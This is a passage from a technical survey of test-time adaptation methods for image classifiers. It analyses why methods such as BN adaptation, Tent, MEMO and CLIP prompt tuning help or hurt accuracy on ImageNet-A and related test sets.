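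4. Graduate students who had memorised the classes picked clear, high-quality photographs that showed only one of them.

The search for dragonflies returned 81,413 photographs. The ResNet-50 filter left 8,925, the limit on repeated confusions left 1,452, and the students chose 80. ResNet-50 therefore failed badly on about one in nine of the photographs found, and the final set contains about one in a thousand of them. Because of this selection, accuracy on ImageNet-A doesn't measure how often a model fails on photographs in general.

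### Typical causes of error

After viewing tens of thousands of candidate photographs, Hendrycks and colleagues described several kinds of mistake. Classifiers sometimes apply a concept too widely, mistaking thin radiating lines for a harvestman (a long-legged relative of spiders) or a digital clock for a calculator. They also make mistakes by relying on colour and texture. Background objects can mislead them too, so they may predict a shovel from snow, a nail from wood, or a hummingbird from a hummingbird feeder. Classifiers labelled different pictures of a swimming alligator as a cliff, a lynx and a fox squirrel.

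These errors have no common visual cause. Fog lowers the contrast of every image in a stream, so one correction can help with all of them, but a correction that made the classifier rely less on snow would not help it recognize the alligator. The limit of 15 photographs per confusion also removes some of the regularity the errors had. If ResNet-50 often mistakes Persian cats for lynxes, a single change to the model might fix hundreds of these errors, but the test set contains at most 15 of them.

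### Why ResNet-50 scores zero and other models score higher

ImageNet-A excludes every photograph that ResNet-50 classified correctly, so the standard model fails on it by design. *MEMO* (Zhang, Levine and Finn, 2021) measured its accuracy at 0.0%.

A different ResNet-50, which Hendrycks and colleagues trained from scratch, scored 2.17%. The filter removed only the images that the models used for filtering classified correctly, and a separately trained model fails on slightly different images. If the filter had mostly selected accidental failures of one set of weights, the new model would have scored much higher.

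Models that differ more from the filter models do better. These are some of the accuracies that Hendrycks and colleagues measured without adaptation, in percent:

| Model | Accuracy on ImageNet-A |
|---|---:|
| ResNet-50, newly trained | 2.2 |
| ResNet-50 with AugMix | 3.8 |
| ResNet-152 | 6.1 |
| ResNet-50 with CutMix | 7.3 |
| ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet-21K | 11.4 |
| Res2Net-50 | 14.6 |
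| DeiT-small | 19.0 |
| DeiT-base | 28.2 |

CutMix pastes part of one training image into another. ImageNet-21K has about ten times as many images as standard ImageNet. Res2Net changes the building blocks of a ResNet. DeiT is a vision transformer trained on standard ImageNet with strong augmentation.

The comparison between ResNet-50 and the other models is unfair. ImageNet-A includes photographs that DeiT gets right and ResNet-50 gets wrong, but the selection removed any for which the reverse was true. Part of DeiT's lead therefore comes from the selection. Comparisons among models that weren't used for the filtering are safer, although a close relative of ResNet-50 may still be at a disadvantage.

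Hendrycks and colleagues also took their model that had scored 2.17%, fine-tuned it on 80% of the ImageNet-A photographs with the correct labels, and tested it on the remaining 20%. Its accuracy stayed below 2%. The experiment was small, with about 30 photographs per class, but if training on thousands of labelled examples from the test set didn't improve accuracy on the rest, adapting the same model to unlabelled ones is unlikely to.

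### BN adaptation and Tent

Schneider and colleagues found that BN adaptation left ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-A below 1%, whatever the batch size. They suggest the main problem is the features the model has learned to use, which new means and variances can't fix.

The feature statistics do differ from those of ordinary photographs. Hendrycks and colleagues measured the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the means and covariances of a network's features on two sets of images. The distance was about 1 between ImageNet's validation and test sets and about 50 between the validation set and ImageNet-A. ImageNet-A's smaller number of classes and images probably accounts for some of this distance. The rest may reflect what the photographs show. For example, if a channel responds to leaves and ImageNet-A has more animals half hidden in foliage, the channel's mean rises. BN adaptation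 subtracts the higher mean, but this doesn't help the model recognize the animal.

For a model that starts at zero, adaptation can't do any harm. Zhang and colleagues therefore also tested models with some accuracy to lose. Two are ResNet-50s with special training: one used DeepAugment and AugMix, and the other used CutMix and MoEx, which exchanges feature statistics between training images. The last, RVT*-small, is a vision transformer designed for robustness, and unlike ViT-B/16 it has BN layers. The table shows accuracy in percent and gains in points, with Tent's gain on ImageNet-R for comparison:

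| Model | Unadapted, ImageNet-A | BN adaptation, ImageNet-A | Tent, ImageNet-A | Tent, ImageNet-R |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ResNet-50 | 0.0 | +0.2 | +0.2 | +6.2 |
| ResNet-50, DeepAugment and AugMix | 3.9 | −0.7 | −0.6 | +6.3 |
| ResNet-50, MoEx and CutMix | 8.1 | −2.0 | −2.5 | +5.8 |
| RVT*-small | 26.1 | −4.4 | −8.2 | +1.6 |

Every model that started with some accuracy lost part of it, and the losses of two points or more are far too large to be sampling error on 7,500 photographs. ResNet-50's gain of 0.2 points is about 15 photographs, fewer than the roughly 38 that random guessing among the 200 classes would get right.

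Most of the accuracy the ResNet-50s lose under Tent must be lost within a single batch, not through gradual collapse. When Zhang and colleagues ran Tent episodically, so that errors could not build up from batch to batch, the model trained with MoEx and CutMix lost 2.8 points, slightly more than the 2.5 it lost when Tent ran continuously. The BN statistics are a likely source, because BN adaptation alone lowered this model's accuracy by 2.0 points, even with equal weight on the training statistics and batches of 256, and Tent uses no training statistics.

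### What entropy minimisation does when the leading class is wrong

Entropy minimisation has a problem of its own on such images. As the formula for Tent's gradient implies, a step on one image changes the score of each class in proportion to p꜀(ln p꜀ + H). Suppose the model gives a wrong class a probability of 0.6, the correct class 0.1, and 30 other classes 0.01 each. The entropy is then 1.92, and the three kinds of class change as follows:

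| Class | Probability | Change in score (relative units) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Wrong, leading | 0.6 | +0.84 |
| Correct | 0.1 | −0.04 |
| Each of the others | 0.01 | −0.03 |

The step raises the wrong class and lowers the correct one. With other numbers, the leading class would still gain more than any other unless it were tied, because the rise increases with p꜀ among the classes above the threshold e⁻ᴴ. If the leading class is wrong, the image's own contribution to the update puts the correct class further behind.

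A misclassified image can only benefit from updates that come from other images. Although ResNet-50 initially classified only a small minority of ImageNet-C's noisy images correctly, Tent could improve it because the noise affected all the images in much the same way. On ImageNet-A, the standard ResNet-50 starts with no correct predictions, and the images have no common distortion to undo.

The filters in EATA and SAR can't solve this for ResNet-50. They drop predictions with an entropy above 2.76, so they keep the example above, and EATA would give it more than twice the weight of a prediction at the threshold. The construction of ImageNet-A limits only the probability of the correct class, to 15%, so ResNet-50 can still be confident in a wrong one. No entropy threshold can separate right predictions from wrong ones if all of them are wrong.

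Rusak, Schneider and colleagues (2021) found the same problem with robust pseudo-labelling in *Adapting ImageNet-scale models to complex distribution shifts with self-learning*, later renamed *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning*. The method raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 0% to 0.13%, or about ten photographs, which they note is close to the 0.1% expected from random guessing among 1,000 classes. The photographs were chosen because ResNet-50 misclassified them, so its pseudo-labels are wrong, and training on them changes the model's predictions without teaching it the correct classes.

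### How MEMO adapts to one photograph

MEMO, short for "marginal entropy minimization with one test point", treats each photograph separately. Its training signal comes from how the prediction changes when the photograph is altered slightly.

1. It makes B altered copies of the photograph with random AugMix operations, which exclude distortions similar to those in ImageNet-C.
2. The model classifies every copy, and MEMO averages the B sets of probabilities into a single prediction p̄.
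3. It computes the entropy of p̄ and takes one gradient step on all of the model's parameters to reduce it.
4. The updated model classifies the original photograph, and this prediction counts towards the score.
5. MEMO restores the original parameters before the next photograph.

The reset matters. When Zhang and colleagues let the changes accumulate in preliminary runs, the model tended to collapse.

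Averaging first can reverse the direction of the update. Consider two classes, and suppose the model gives the correct one a probability of 0.4 on the original photograph and 0.3, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.7 on four copies. Tent would push the original further towards the wrong class. The average over the copies is 0.55, so the correct class leads there. If pᵢ is the probability of the correct class on copy i, MEMO moves that copy's logit gap in proportion to

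ln(p̄ / (1 − p̄)) · pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

The first factor is the same for all copies and is positive in this example, so even the copy at 0.3 moves towards the correct class. If the same parameter change also moves the original photograph towards that class, its prediction may become correct. But if the wrong class leads in the average, MEMO reinforces the error, as Tent does.

*Self-Bootstrapping for Versatile Test-Time Adaptation* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces SPA, which also uses altered copies of each image but takes the model's prediction on the original as the target. It makes each copy by masking some of the image's low frequencies or adding noise, and it skips images on which the model is no more confident about the original than about the copy. When the model misclassifies the original photograph, the target is wrong even if the model is more confident about the original, and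 SPA, unlike MEMO, has no way to overrule that prediction.

### MEMO's results by model

Zhang and colleagues compared MEMO with two other ways to use a single photograph: single-image BN adaptation and test-time augmentation. Test-time augmentation averages the predictions on the altered copies and uses the average as the answer, without changing the model. MEMO itself includes single-image BN adaptation by default, except on the Instagram-pretrained model. Accuracy is in percent and gains are in points:

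| Model | Unadapted | Single-image BN | Test-time augmentation | MEMO |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ResNet-50 | 0.0 | +0.6 | +1.6 | +0.9 |
| ResNet-50, DeepAugment and AugMix | 3.9 | +0.7 | +2.6 | +1.3 |
| ResNet-50, MoEx and CutMix | 8.1 | +0.8 | +2.4 | +2.9 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 10.0 | +1.2 | +6.8 | +5.7 |
| RVT*-small | 26.1 | −0.5 | +5.0 | +4.1 |
| ResNeXt-101, Instagram pretraining | 45.1 | −4.0 | +5.8 | +11.7 |

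MEMO improved all six models, but on four of them, averaging the predictions over altered copies of the photograph did better. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from using several versions of the photograph, and changing the weights often adds nothing. The clear exception is the Instagram-pretrained ResNeXt-101, which MEMO raised to 56.8%, almost six points higher than averaging did. Zhang and colleagues suggest that MEMO may work especially well with large-scale pretraining. This is plausible because a stronger model is more often right on the altered copies, but the evidence comes from only one model.

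MEMO's gain on the standard ResNet-50 means little. The model's accuracy starts at exactly zero, so it can only rise, and MEMO's 0.9% is below the 2.17% that Hendrycks and colleagues got just by training the same architecture again.

Zhang and colleagues also tested a variant that minimises the average entropy of the predictions for the separate copies instead of the entropy of their average prediction. On RVT*-small it gained 4.2 points, about the same as MEMO, although it does not explicitly reward agreement between copies. Entropy minimisation can therefore help on ImageNet-A when the model sees many versions of one photograph and is reset before the next. The same model lost 8.2 points with Tent, which computes its BN statistics from a batch of unrelated photographs and keeps its updates from one batch to the next. The two runs differ in too many ways to identify the cause of the loss.

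MEMO is also slow. On ResNet-50 with 64 copies, it took 0.97 seconds per photograph, compared with 0.77 for test-time augmentation and 0.03 for single-image BN adaptation. That comes to about two hours for the 7,500 photographs. Most of the time goes into making the copies, and with four copies MEMO took 0.10 seconds per photograph.

### Single-image BN adaptation and Instagram pretraining

The two ResNeXt-101 models have the same architecture, but single-image BN adaptation raised one model's accuracy by 1.2 points and lowered the other's by 4.0. Sampling error can't explain either result. Even the smaller change is a net gain of 90 correctly classified photographs, which would be statistically significant even if no photograph was classified correctly both before and after adaptation.

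The training statistics count as 16 images, so the photograph has a weight of only 1/17. Accuracy still falls by four points, which suggests that the pretrained model depends closely on its stored statistics. This is consistent with the results on ImageNet-C, where BN adaptation gave the same model no real gain. If the stored statistics already suit unusual photographs, a single image can only make them noisier.

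This doesn't explain why the ordinary ResNeXt-101 gained. The adjustment may have corrected a real mismatch, or it may have changed the predictions more or less at random. Random changes favour a model that is wrong on 90% of photographs chosen because a closely related model got them wrong, since it has few correct answers to lose. Shuffling the statistics between photographs would help to distinguish the two explanations. If another photograph's statistics gave the same gain, the adjustment would not be correcting anything specific to the image.

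### EfficientNet-L2 and the claim to be first

Rusak and colleagues reached 85.2% with EfficientNet-L2 and robust pseudo-labelling, the highest accuracy among these adaptation results. Entropy minimisation reached 84.5% with the same model. The unadapted model scored 83.5%, so the gains were 1.7 and 1.0 points. On ImageNet-R, the same two methods raised this model's accuracy by 6.1 and 3.8 points.

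With robust pseudo-labelling, the model classified 128 more photographs correctly, reducing its errors by about a tenth. This gain is statistically significant even if the adapted and unadapted models had no errors in common. Entropy minimisation gained 75 photographs, which is significant only if exactly one of the two models was right on fewer than about 1,460 photographs. That is likely, since the two models made about 2,400 errors in total and probably shared many of them.

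The pseudo-labels were useful here and not on ResNet-50 because EfficientNet-L2 had a higher starting accuracy. About five in six were correct, so most updates reinforced the right class. Rusak and colleagues also left EfficientNet-L2's BN statistics unchanged, because they expected little benefit from adapting them in a model trained on so much data. This avoided the step that had hurt most of the models in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. EfficientNet-L2 also takes images of 475 × 475 pixels, compared with 224 × 224 for ResNet-50, which probably contributes to its high accuracy before adaptation, along with its size and training data.

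Zhang and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, MEMO was the first test-time adaptation method to improve accuracy on ImageNet-A. But Rusak and colleagues had already reported the improvement from 83.5% to 85.2% in the first version of their paper, posted under its original title in April 2021. MEMO followed in October 2021, and Zhang and colleagues kept the claim in a revised version that cites work from 2022. The claim could still hold for methods that adapt to one image at a time, since Rusak and colleagues adapted their model over the whole test set.

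### Whether adaptation is unstable on ImageNet-A

Recent studies have covered ImageNet-A less than the other three test sets. Sreeram and colleagues covered ImageNet-R and ImageNet-V2, and Han and colleagues added ImageNet-Sketch, but neither group included ImageNet-A.

Deng, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Generate Gradients for Test-Time Adaptation via Test-Time Training Layers*, do test on ImageNet-A. Their method, MGTTA, passes each gradient through a small network that uses earlier gradients to correct it. They train this network beforehand on 128 unlabelled images from ImageNet-C, using FOA's combination of entropy and feature statistics as the loss. They report that MGTTA outperforms existing methods on ImageNet-A, ImageNet-C, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. However, Tent can lose accuracy on ImageNet-A, so outperforming methods such as Tent is a weaker result than improving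 on the unadapted model. The design also assumes that unreliable gradients are brief fluctuations around a useful long-term direction, which fits a stream of foggy images better than ImageNet-A's collection of unrelated mistakes.

*MoETTA* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports standard deviations over three random seeds for a stream that mixes ImageNet-A with three much larger test sets. If the stream contains every image from each set, less than 1% of its images come from ImageNet-A, so even a large change in accuracy on them would hardly affect the overall accuracy.

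"Unstable" could mean that the result of one method on one model changes with the random seed, the order of the images or the learning rate. None of the results above establish this for ImageNet-A. Zhang and colleagues and Rusak and colleagues give a single figure for each model and method, and Rusak and colleagues chose their learning rates on ImageNet-C. Their repeated runs with ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C varied very little, but that stream has a systematic shift, so those runs are weak evidence about ImageNet-A. The losses that Zhang and colleagues measured look consistent, since BN adaptation and both forms of Tent lowered the accuracy of every model that started above zero.

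Adaptation lowered accuracy by 8.2 points with Tent on RVT*-small but raised it by 1.7 points with robust pseudo-labelling on EfficientNet-L2. Starting accuracy may explain the difference, since self-training needs predictions that are mostly right, but the evidence is incomplete. Among models with starting accuracies between 3.9% and 26.1%, Tent's losses were larger for the more accurate models, partly because they had more correct answers to lose. Accuracy rose only on EfficientNet-L2, which started at 83.5% but also differs from the other models in size and training data and kept its original BN statistics.

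Separating these factors would require running one method, with the BN statistics fixed, on models with starting accuracies between 26% and 84%, and repeating each run with several seeds and learning rates. If starting accuracy determines whether the method helps, the gain should turn positive at about the same accuracy in different architectures.

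## CLIP models: adaptation on the same four test sets

CLIP is a pair of neural networks trained on images from the web and their captions. One network turns an image into a vector, the other turns a text into a vector, and training brings the vectors of matching images and captions together. To use CLIP as a classifier, one writes a description of each class, usually "a photo of a" followed by the class name. The predicted class is the one whose description lies nearest to the image. If v is the vector of image x and t꜀ the vector of the description of class c, then

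p(c | x) = exp(s · cos(v, t꜀)) / Σ exp(s · cos(v, tⱼ))

where the sum runs over all classes j and s is a constant learned in training. With s = 100, an image with a similarity of 0.30 to "a photo of a lynx" and 0.28 to "a photo of a Persian cat" gets a lynx probability e², or about 7.4, times as high as its Persian cat probability.

CLIP can classify ImageNet's classes without any labelled ImageNet images. Radford and colleagues, who introduced it in 2021, tested it on images that differ from ImageNet's without being artificially corrupted. *Test-Time Prompt Tuning for Zero-Shot Generalization in Vision-Language Models* (Shu, Nie and colleagues, 2022) followed their setting and used ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. Later studies of adaptation kept these four sets to make their results comparable. Most use a CLIP model whose image network is a ResNet-50 or a ViT-B/16,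 called CLIP-ResNet-50 and CLIP-ViT-B/16 below to distinguish them from the ImageNet-trained models.

### Test-time prompt tuning

Test-time prompt tuning (TPT), by Shu and colleagues, changes the class descriptions without changing either network. It uses MEMO's objective, minimising the entropy of the average prediction over altered copies of one photograph, and adds a filter.

1. TPT makes 63 random crops of the test photograph, enlarges them to full size and adds the original, which gives 64 views.
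2. CLIP classifies each view with the prompt "a photo of a".
3. TPT keeps the 10% of views with the lowest entropy, about six, and averages their class probabilities.
4. It computes the entropy of this average and takes one gradient step to reduce it, changing only the four vectors that represent the words "a photo of a".
5. CLIP classifies the original photograph with the changed prompt.
6. TPT restores the prompt before the next photograph.

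The filter is used because a random crop may miss the object. All class descriptions contain the same four vectors, so one step changes every description but leaves the photograph's vector unchanged.

The table shows the gains that Shu and colleagues measured, in points, next to those from a simpler technique that averages 80 hand-written prompts and does not adapt to the test image:

| Test set | CLIP-ResNet-50, unadapted | TPT | 80 prompts | CLIP-ViT-B/16, unadapted | TPT | 80 prompts |
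|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ImageNet-A | 21.8 | +4.8 | +1.4 | 47.9 | +6.9 | +2.0 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 51.4 | +3.3 | +1.5 | 60.9 | +2.6 | +1.0 |
| ImageNet-R | 56.2 | +3.0 | +4.6 | 74.0 | +3.1 | +3.7 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 33.4 | +1.7 | +2.1 | 46.1 | +1.9 | +2.2 |
| ImageNet validation set | 58.2 | +2.6 | +1.7 | 66.7 | +2.3 | +1.6 |

Both models gain the most on ImageNet-A, where BN adaptation fails. Over three random seeds, CLIP-ViT-B/16 averaged 54.5% on this test set, with a standard deviation of only 0.26 points. On ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, TPT did slightly worse than the 80 prompts, which need no gradients.

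TPT's gain on ImageNet-V2 is close to its gain on the original validation set. TPT therefore seems to make CLIP somewhat better at classifying photographs in general, with little sign that it corrects whatever makes ImageNet-V2 harder.

### Crops, votes and the confidence filter

TPT combines three things that could each raise accuracy: many views of one photograph, a filter that discards most of them, and an update to the prompt. Shu and colleagues tested some of the combinations on CLIP-ResNet-50 (gains in points):

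| Technique | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Average of the views, no update | +0.9 | +0.6 | −4.9 | −3.9 |
| Majority vote of the views, no update | +3.8 | +2.2 | −1.4 | −1.1 |
| Update without the filter | +1.8 | +2.3 | +1.3 | +0.9 |
| TPT: update with the filter | +4.8 | +3.3 | +3.0 | +1.7 |

The TPT paper concluded that averaging and voting can't match TPT. But averaging and voting apparently used all the views of each image, including those that missed the object, while TPT used only the most confident tenth. The comparison doesn't include a vote among only the most confident views. Even so, voting gave about four fifths of TPT's gain on ImageNet-A.

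Farina, Franchi and colleagues (2024), in *Frustratingly Easy Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models*, supplied the missing comparison with ZERO. It keeps the most confident views, lets each vote for its leading class, and never changes the model. Sheng, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Progress?*, ran ZERO, TPT and 13 other methods with the same CLIP models, the prompt "a photo of a" and, for methods that use augmented views, a fixed recipe of 64 views made with AugMix. These are some of their results for CLIP-ViT-B/16 (accuracy in percent):

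| Method | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Unadapted | 47.8 | 60.8 | 74.0 | 46.2 |
| TPT | 54.8 | 63.4 | 77.1 | 47.9 |
| MTA | 57.0 | 63.6 | 77.0 | 48.5 |
| TPS | 58.2 | 63.7 | 77.0 | 48.2 |
| ZERO | 59.8 | 64.2 | 77.4 | 48.6 |
| DMN, one view | 48.1 | 60.9 | 74.2 | 48.0 |
| DMN, 64 views | 59.5 | 63.8 | 76.8 | 50.0 |
| ECALP | 47.4 | 61.4 | 75.8 | 50.9 |

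MTA, from *On the test-time zero-shot generalization of vision-language models* (2024), also leaves the model unchanged. It searches for the region where the image vectors of the views lie closest together and weights the views accordingly. TPS takes a gradient step like TPT's, but shifts the finished class vectors instead of the prompt. DMN stores the features of earlier test images and compares new images with them. ECALP links test images and class descriptions in a graph and passes labels between neighbours.

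ZERO beat TPT on all four sets, by five points on ImageNet-A and by less than one point on the other three. On ImageNet-A, the version of DMN that uses a single view per image gained almost nothing, while the version that uses 64 views gained nearly 12 points.

ECALP uses one view per image and learns from the other images in the test stream. It was the best method on ImageNet-Sketch, where it gained almost five points, but it scored slightly below the unadapted model on ImageNet-A. Evidently, other drawings help CLIP recognise a drawing, while the photographs in ImageNet-A are too unrelated to help much.

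Crops likely help most on ImageNet-A in part because many of its photographs have backgrounds that mislead a classifier. A crop can remove a hummingbird feeder, for example, and enlarge the bird. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found some support for this in *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* when they replaced AugMix, which distorts the image as well as cropping it, with simpler random crops. On ImageNet-A, TPT rose from 52.0% to 53.8% and TPS from 58.5% to 62.0%. On ImageNet-R, the change made no difference.

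### How much the prompt update contributes

Sukumar and Thayasiyam (2026), in *What Entropy-Based View Selection Cannot See*, varied one stage of the procedure at a time on ImageNet-A, using the same views throughout. View selection accounted for 18.94 points, the method of combining views for 2.13, and the gradient step for −0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero.

The 18.94-point gain overstates the benefit for a user because it apparently compares the selected views with unselected ones. The unselected views score about 40%, while the unadapted CLIP-ViT-B/16 scores 48% on the uncropped photographs. The selected views gain roughly 12 points over the unadapted model.

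A gradient step that adds no accuracy is consistent with TPT's gain of 6.9 points because the methods produce their answers differently. TPT classifies only the original photograph at the end, so the crops can affect the prediction only through the updated prompt. Sukumar and Thayasiyam take the answer from the selected views themselves, which already contain the information the update would pass on. The update helps TPT as designed, but a simpler procedure scores higher without it.

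Huang and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Increasing the number of gradient steps per photograph from 1 to 20 raised TPT's accuracy on ImageNet-A from 52.0% to 56.1%, but took 15 times as much computing time. In their experiments, ZERO reached the same 56.1% without any gradient steps. Repeated updates may slowly bring the prediction for the original photograph into line with the predictions for the confident crops. With a single step, increasing the number of views added 3.8 points to TPT's accuracy, and using the filter added about 3.

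The update may add so little partly because of the filter. Confident predictions have small gradients under entropy minimisation, and Sukumar and Thayasiyam point out that the filter keeps the views with the smallest gradients.

Ma, Li and Xiang (2025), in *Decoupled Entropy Minimization*, call this weakness of entropy minimisation "reward collapse". They split the entropy into two terms,

H = −Σ p꜀z꜀ + ln Σ exp(z꜀)

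where z꜀ is the score of class c before conversion to a probability. Minimising the first term raises the leading classes, and minimising the second holds them back. Their method rescales the gradient so that confident predictions count for more, and replaces the second term with one that discourages classes the model already predicts too often. They tested it by modifying Tent on ImageNet-trained models, apparently on the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C. Rescaling alone added 3.7 points to Tent on ResNet-50 and 0.9 on ViT-B/16. The full method added 4.8 and 8.4, so on ViT-B/16 most of the improvement came from discouraging overused classes.

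Small gradients can't fully explain why TPT's update contributes almost nothing, however. TPT takes only one optimiser step, and AdamW scales that first step so that each parameter moves by about the same amount however small its gradient is. Sukumar and Thayasiyam therefore treat the near-zero contribution as a measurement, not as proof that the update has no effect.

Updating the prompt can also lower accuracy. In experiments by Huang and colleagues, a learning rate of 0.05, ten times the usual one, lowered TPT's accuracy on ImageNet-A to 47.4%, slightly below that of the unadapted model. When they stopped restoring the prompt after each image, accuracy dropped below 10% within 2,000 images and ended near 3%.

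### What the filter misses

Low entropy is a rough guide to which view gives the right prediction. Sukumar and Thayasiyam studied images that the averaged prediction got wrong although at least one of the 64 views gave the right answer. These images made up 49% to 73% of all errors, depending on the data set and model. They used half of each image's views to decide whether to include it and the other half to test the filter, so that the choice of images could not bias the test.

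For CLIP-ViT-B/16, a correct view had lower entropy than an incorrect one 50.3% of the time on these images, against 78.8% over all images. Choosing views by entropy gave 20.2% accuracy, compared with 17.2% for choosing at random and 84.0% for choosing with knowledge of the true label. The last figure is an upper limit that no real method is likely to reach, but it shows that the views contain far more correct predictions than the filter selects.

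The fraction of the photograph that each crop contains is known when the crop is made. When Sukumar and Thayasiyam ranked crops by a mixture of entropy and this fraction, favouring large crops, accuracy rose by 1.4 points on both ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. The rises of 0.3 points on ImageNet-A and 0.5 on ImageNet-V2 were not significant on their samples of 2,000 images. They tuned two settings of the new rule and none of the old one, which may account for part of the difference.

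### Other models and other kinds of shift

Sheng and colleagues also tested eight single-image adaptation methods on SigLIP, which has CLIP's two-network design but a different training loss. TPT gained 1.7 points on ImageNet-A and less than one point on each of the other three sets. ZERO raised accuracy on ImageNet-A from 45.1% to 61.8%, gained 2.5 points on ImageNet-V2 and 1.2 on ImageNet-R, and left ImageNet-Sketch unchanged. The large gain on ImageNet-A therefore also occurs with a model other than CLIP, although TPT's gain there is only a tenth of ZERO's.

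In the title of their study, they call progress since TPT limited. That is fair for three of the four sets, where the best method that adapts to one image at a time beat TPT by about a point or less on CLIP-ViT-B/16. It is too harsh for ImageNet-A, where several methods beat TPT by three to five points.

Huang and colleagues compared more than 20 methods on CLIP-ViT-B/16 and included ImageNet-C at severity 5. Their experiments show which methods suit which kind of shift. The table gives the average gain over the four test sets and the gain on ImageNet-C, in points:

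| Method | What it uses or changes | Four test sets | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| TPT | Prompt | +2.7 | 0.0 |
| ZERO | Votes of confident views | +3.7 | −2.6 |
| TPS | Class vectors | +5.8 | +1.9 |
| OnZeta | Memory of the test stream | +2.7 | +3.9 |
| Tent | Normalisation layers | +0.4 | +1.4 |
| SAR | Normalisation layers | +0.3 | +6.1 |
| DeYO | Normalisation layers | +0.7 | +9.5 |

Unadapted CLIP-ViT-B/16 averages 57.2% on the four sets and 25.5% on ImageNet-C, so the corruptions leave plenty of room for improvement. However, TPT raised accuracy only slightly on most corruptions and lowered it from 13.3% to 8.9% on Gaussian noise, where ZERO lowered it to 3.8%. Cropping a noisy photograph doesn't reduce the noise, and enlarging the crop makes the grain coarser. DeYO and SAR show the opposite pattern.

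TPS has an advantage in this table that does not come from adaptation, because Huang and colleagues gave it class descriptions partly written by GPT-4, while TPT started from "a photo of a". With the single plain prompt that Sheng and colleagues used, TPS gained three points on ImageNet-R instead of five.

Adapting normalisation layers can also greatly reduce CLIP's accuracy. BATCLIP, which adjusts these layers continuously, lowered CLIP-ResNet-50 from 33.4% to 5.2% on ImageNet-Sketch and from 21.8% to 9.1% on ImageNet-A. On CLIP-ViT-B/16, it changed the average over the four sets by only 0.3 points. CLIP-ResNet-50 has BN layers, and BN adaptation also harmed models pretrained on Instagram images, so the stored statistics may again be the source of the problem.

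### The cost in calibration and computing time

An unadapted CLIP model knows fairly well how likely it is to be right, and adaptation takes much of this away. Sheng and colleagues measured the expected calibration error of CLIP-ResNet-50, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, in points:

| Method | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Unadapted | 21.3 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 3.1 |
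| C-TPT | 26.8 | 9.5 | 5.5 | 11.4 |
| TPT | 31.1 | 13.9 | 10.6 | 15.3 |
| MTA | 42.7 | 17.8 | 14.9 | 15.0 |
| TPS | 56.7 | 33.0 | 29.3 | 35.0 |
| ECALP | 75.8 | 47.5 | 39.9 | 62.4 |

ECALP was right on 22.3% of ImageNet-A, so a calibration error of 75.8 points means that it gave nearly every answer a confidence close to 100%. ZERO is absent because its votes do not provide a confidence. C-TPT adds a term to TPT's loss that controls how far apart the class descriptions are. This roughly halves the increase in calibration error caused by TPT on three of the sets, but also loses about half of TPT's accuracy gain on ImageNet-A.

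*Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty* (2026) proposes rescaling the class scores after adaptation. If the adapted prediction has lower entropy than the unadapted model's prediction for the same image, the method divides all class scores by a constant just large enough to restore the original entropy. The order of the classes does not change, so accuracy stays the same. On ImageNet-A, where the unadapted model is already badly overconfident, this could at best remove the overconfidence that adaptation added.

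TPT is also slow and uses a lot of memory. With CLIP-ViT-B/16 on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, Sheng and colleagues measured 442 seconds and 14.7 GB of memory for TPT, compared with 71 seconds and 1.4 GB without adaptation. Farina and colleagues describe ZERO as almost ten times faster than TPT. Sheng and colleagues confirmed that ZERO uses much less memory, at 1.6 GB, but it still took 384 seconds. MTA took 124 seconds.

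### Comparison with ImageNet-trained classifiers

CLIP-ResNet-50 scores 21.8% on ImageNet-A and the standard ResNet-50 scores zero, although the standard model scores 18 points higher on ordinary ImageNet photographs. The gap on ImageNet-A is weak evidence of which model is more robust, because the dataset includes only images that the standard ResNet-50 misclassified and was not filtered against CLIP.

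The gains differ because CLIP-ViT-B/16 classifies almost half of ImageNet-A correctly before adaptation, while a ResNet-50 starts at zero. CLIP's confident crops therefore often agree on the correct class. When Shu and colleagues ran MEMO on the standard ResNet-50, it gained 0.8 points on ImageNet-A and 5.2 on ImageNet-R, whereas TPT on CLIP gained more on ImageNet-A than on ImageNet-R.

MEMO also gained 1.8 points on ImageNet-V2 in that experiment, and 1.1 on the original validation set. The gain on ImageNet-V2 is too large to be sampling error, so the finding that adaptation does not help there is not true of every method. Methods that learn from a stream of ImageNet-V2 photographs gain nothing, but using several views of each photograph helps both CLIP and an ImageNet-trained model.

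CLIP learned from web images, so, as with Instagram pretraining, the drawings and cartoons in ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch may already be familiar to it. CLIP-ViT-B/16 scores 74.0% on ImageNet-R, compared with 59.5% for the ImageNet-trained ViT-B/16, even though it scores much lower on ordinary ImageNet photographs (66.7% against 85.2%). A method that improves CLIP's accuracy on renditions may therefore just be making better use of what CLIP had already learned about them, so the gain is weak evidence that the method can adapt a model to an unfamiliar style.

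Even after adaptation, CLIP can be less accurate than a model trained on ImageNet. TPT raises CLIP-ViT-B/16's accuracy on ImageNet-V2 to 63.5%, which is about the same as an unadapted ResNet-50 and 12 points below the ImageNet-trained ViT-B/16.

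## Why papers report different numbers for the same method and test set

With ViT-B/16 on ImageNet-R, Sreeram and colleagues measured 62.2% accuracy for Tent and 65.9% for DeYO, while Xu and colleagues report 63.9% and 68.7%. These differences are large compared with the improvements papers claim for new methods. For example, when Xu and colleagues added their style encoder to Tent, SAR, CoTTA and DeYO, accuracy on ImageNet-R rose by only 0.3 to 1.8 points.

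### Tracing the disagreement on ImageNet-R

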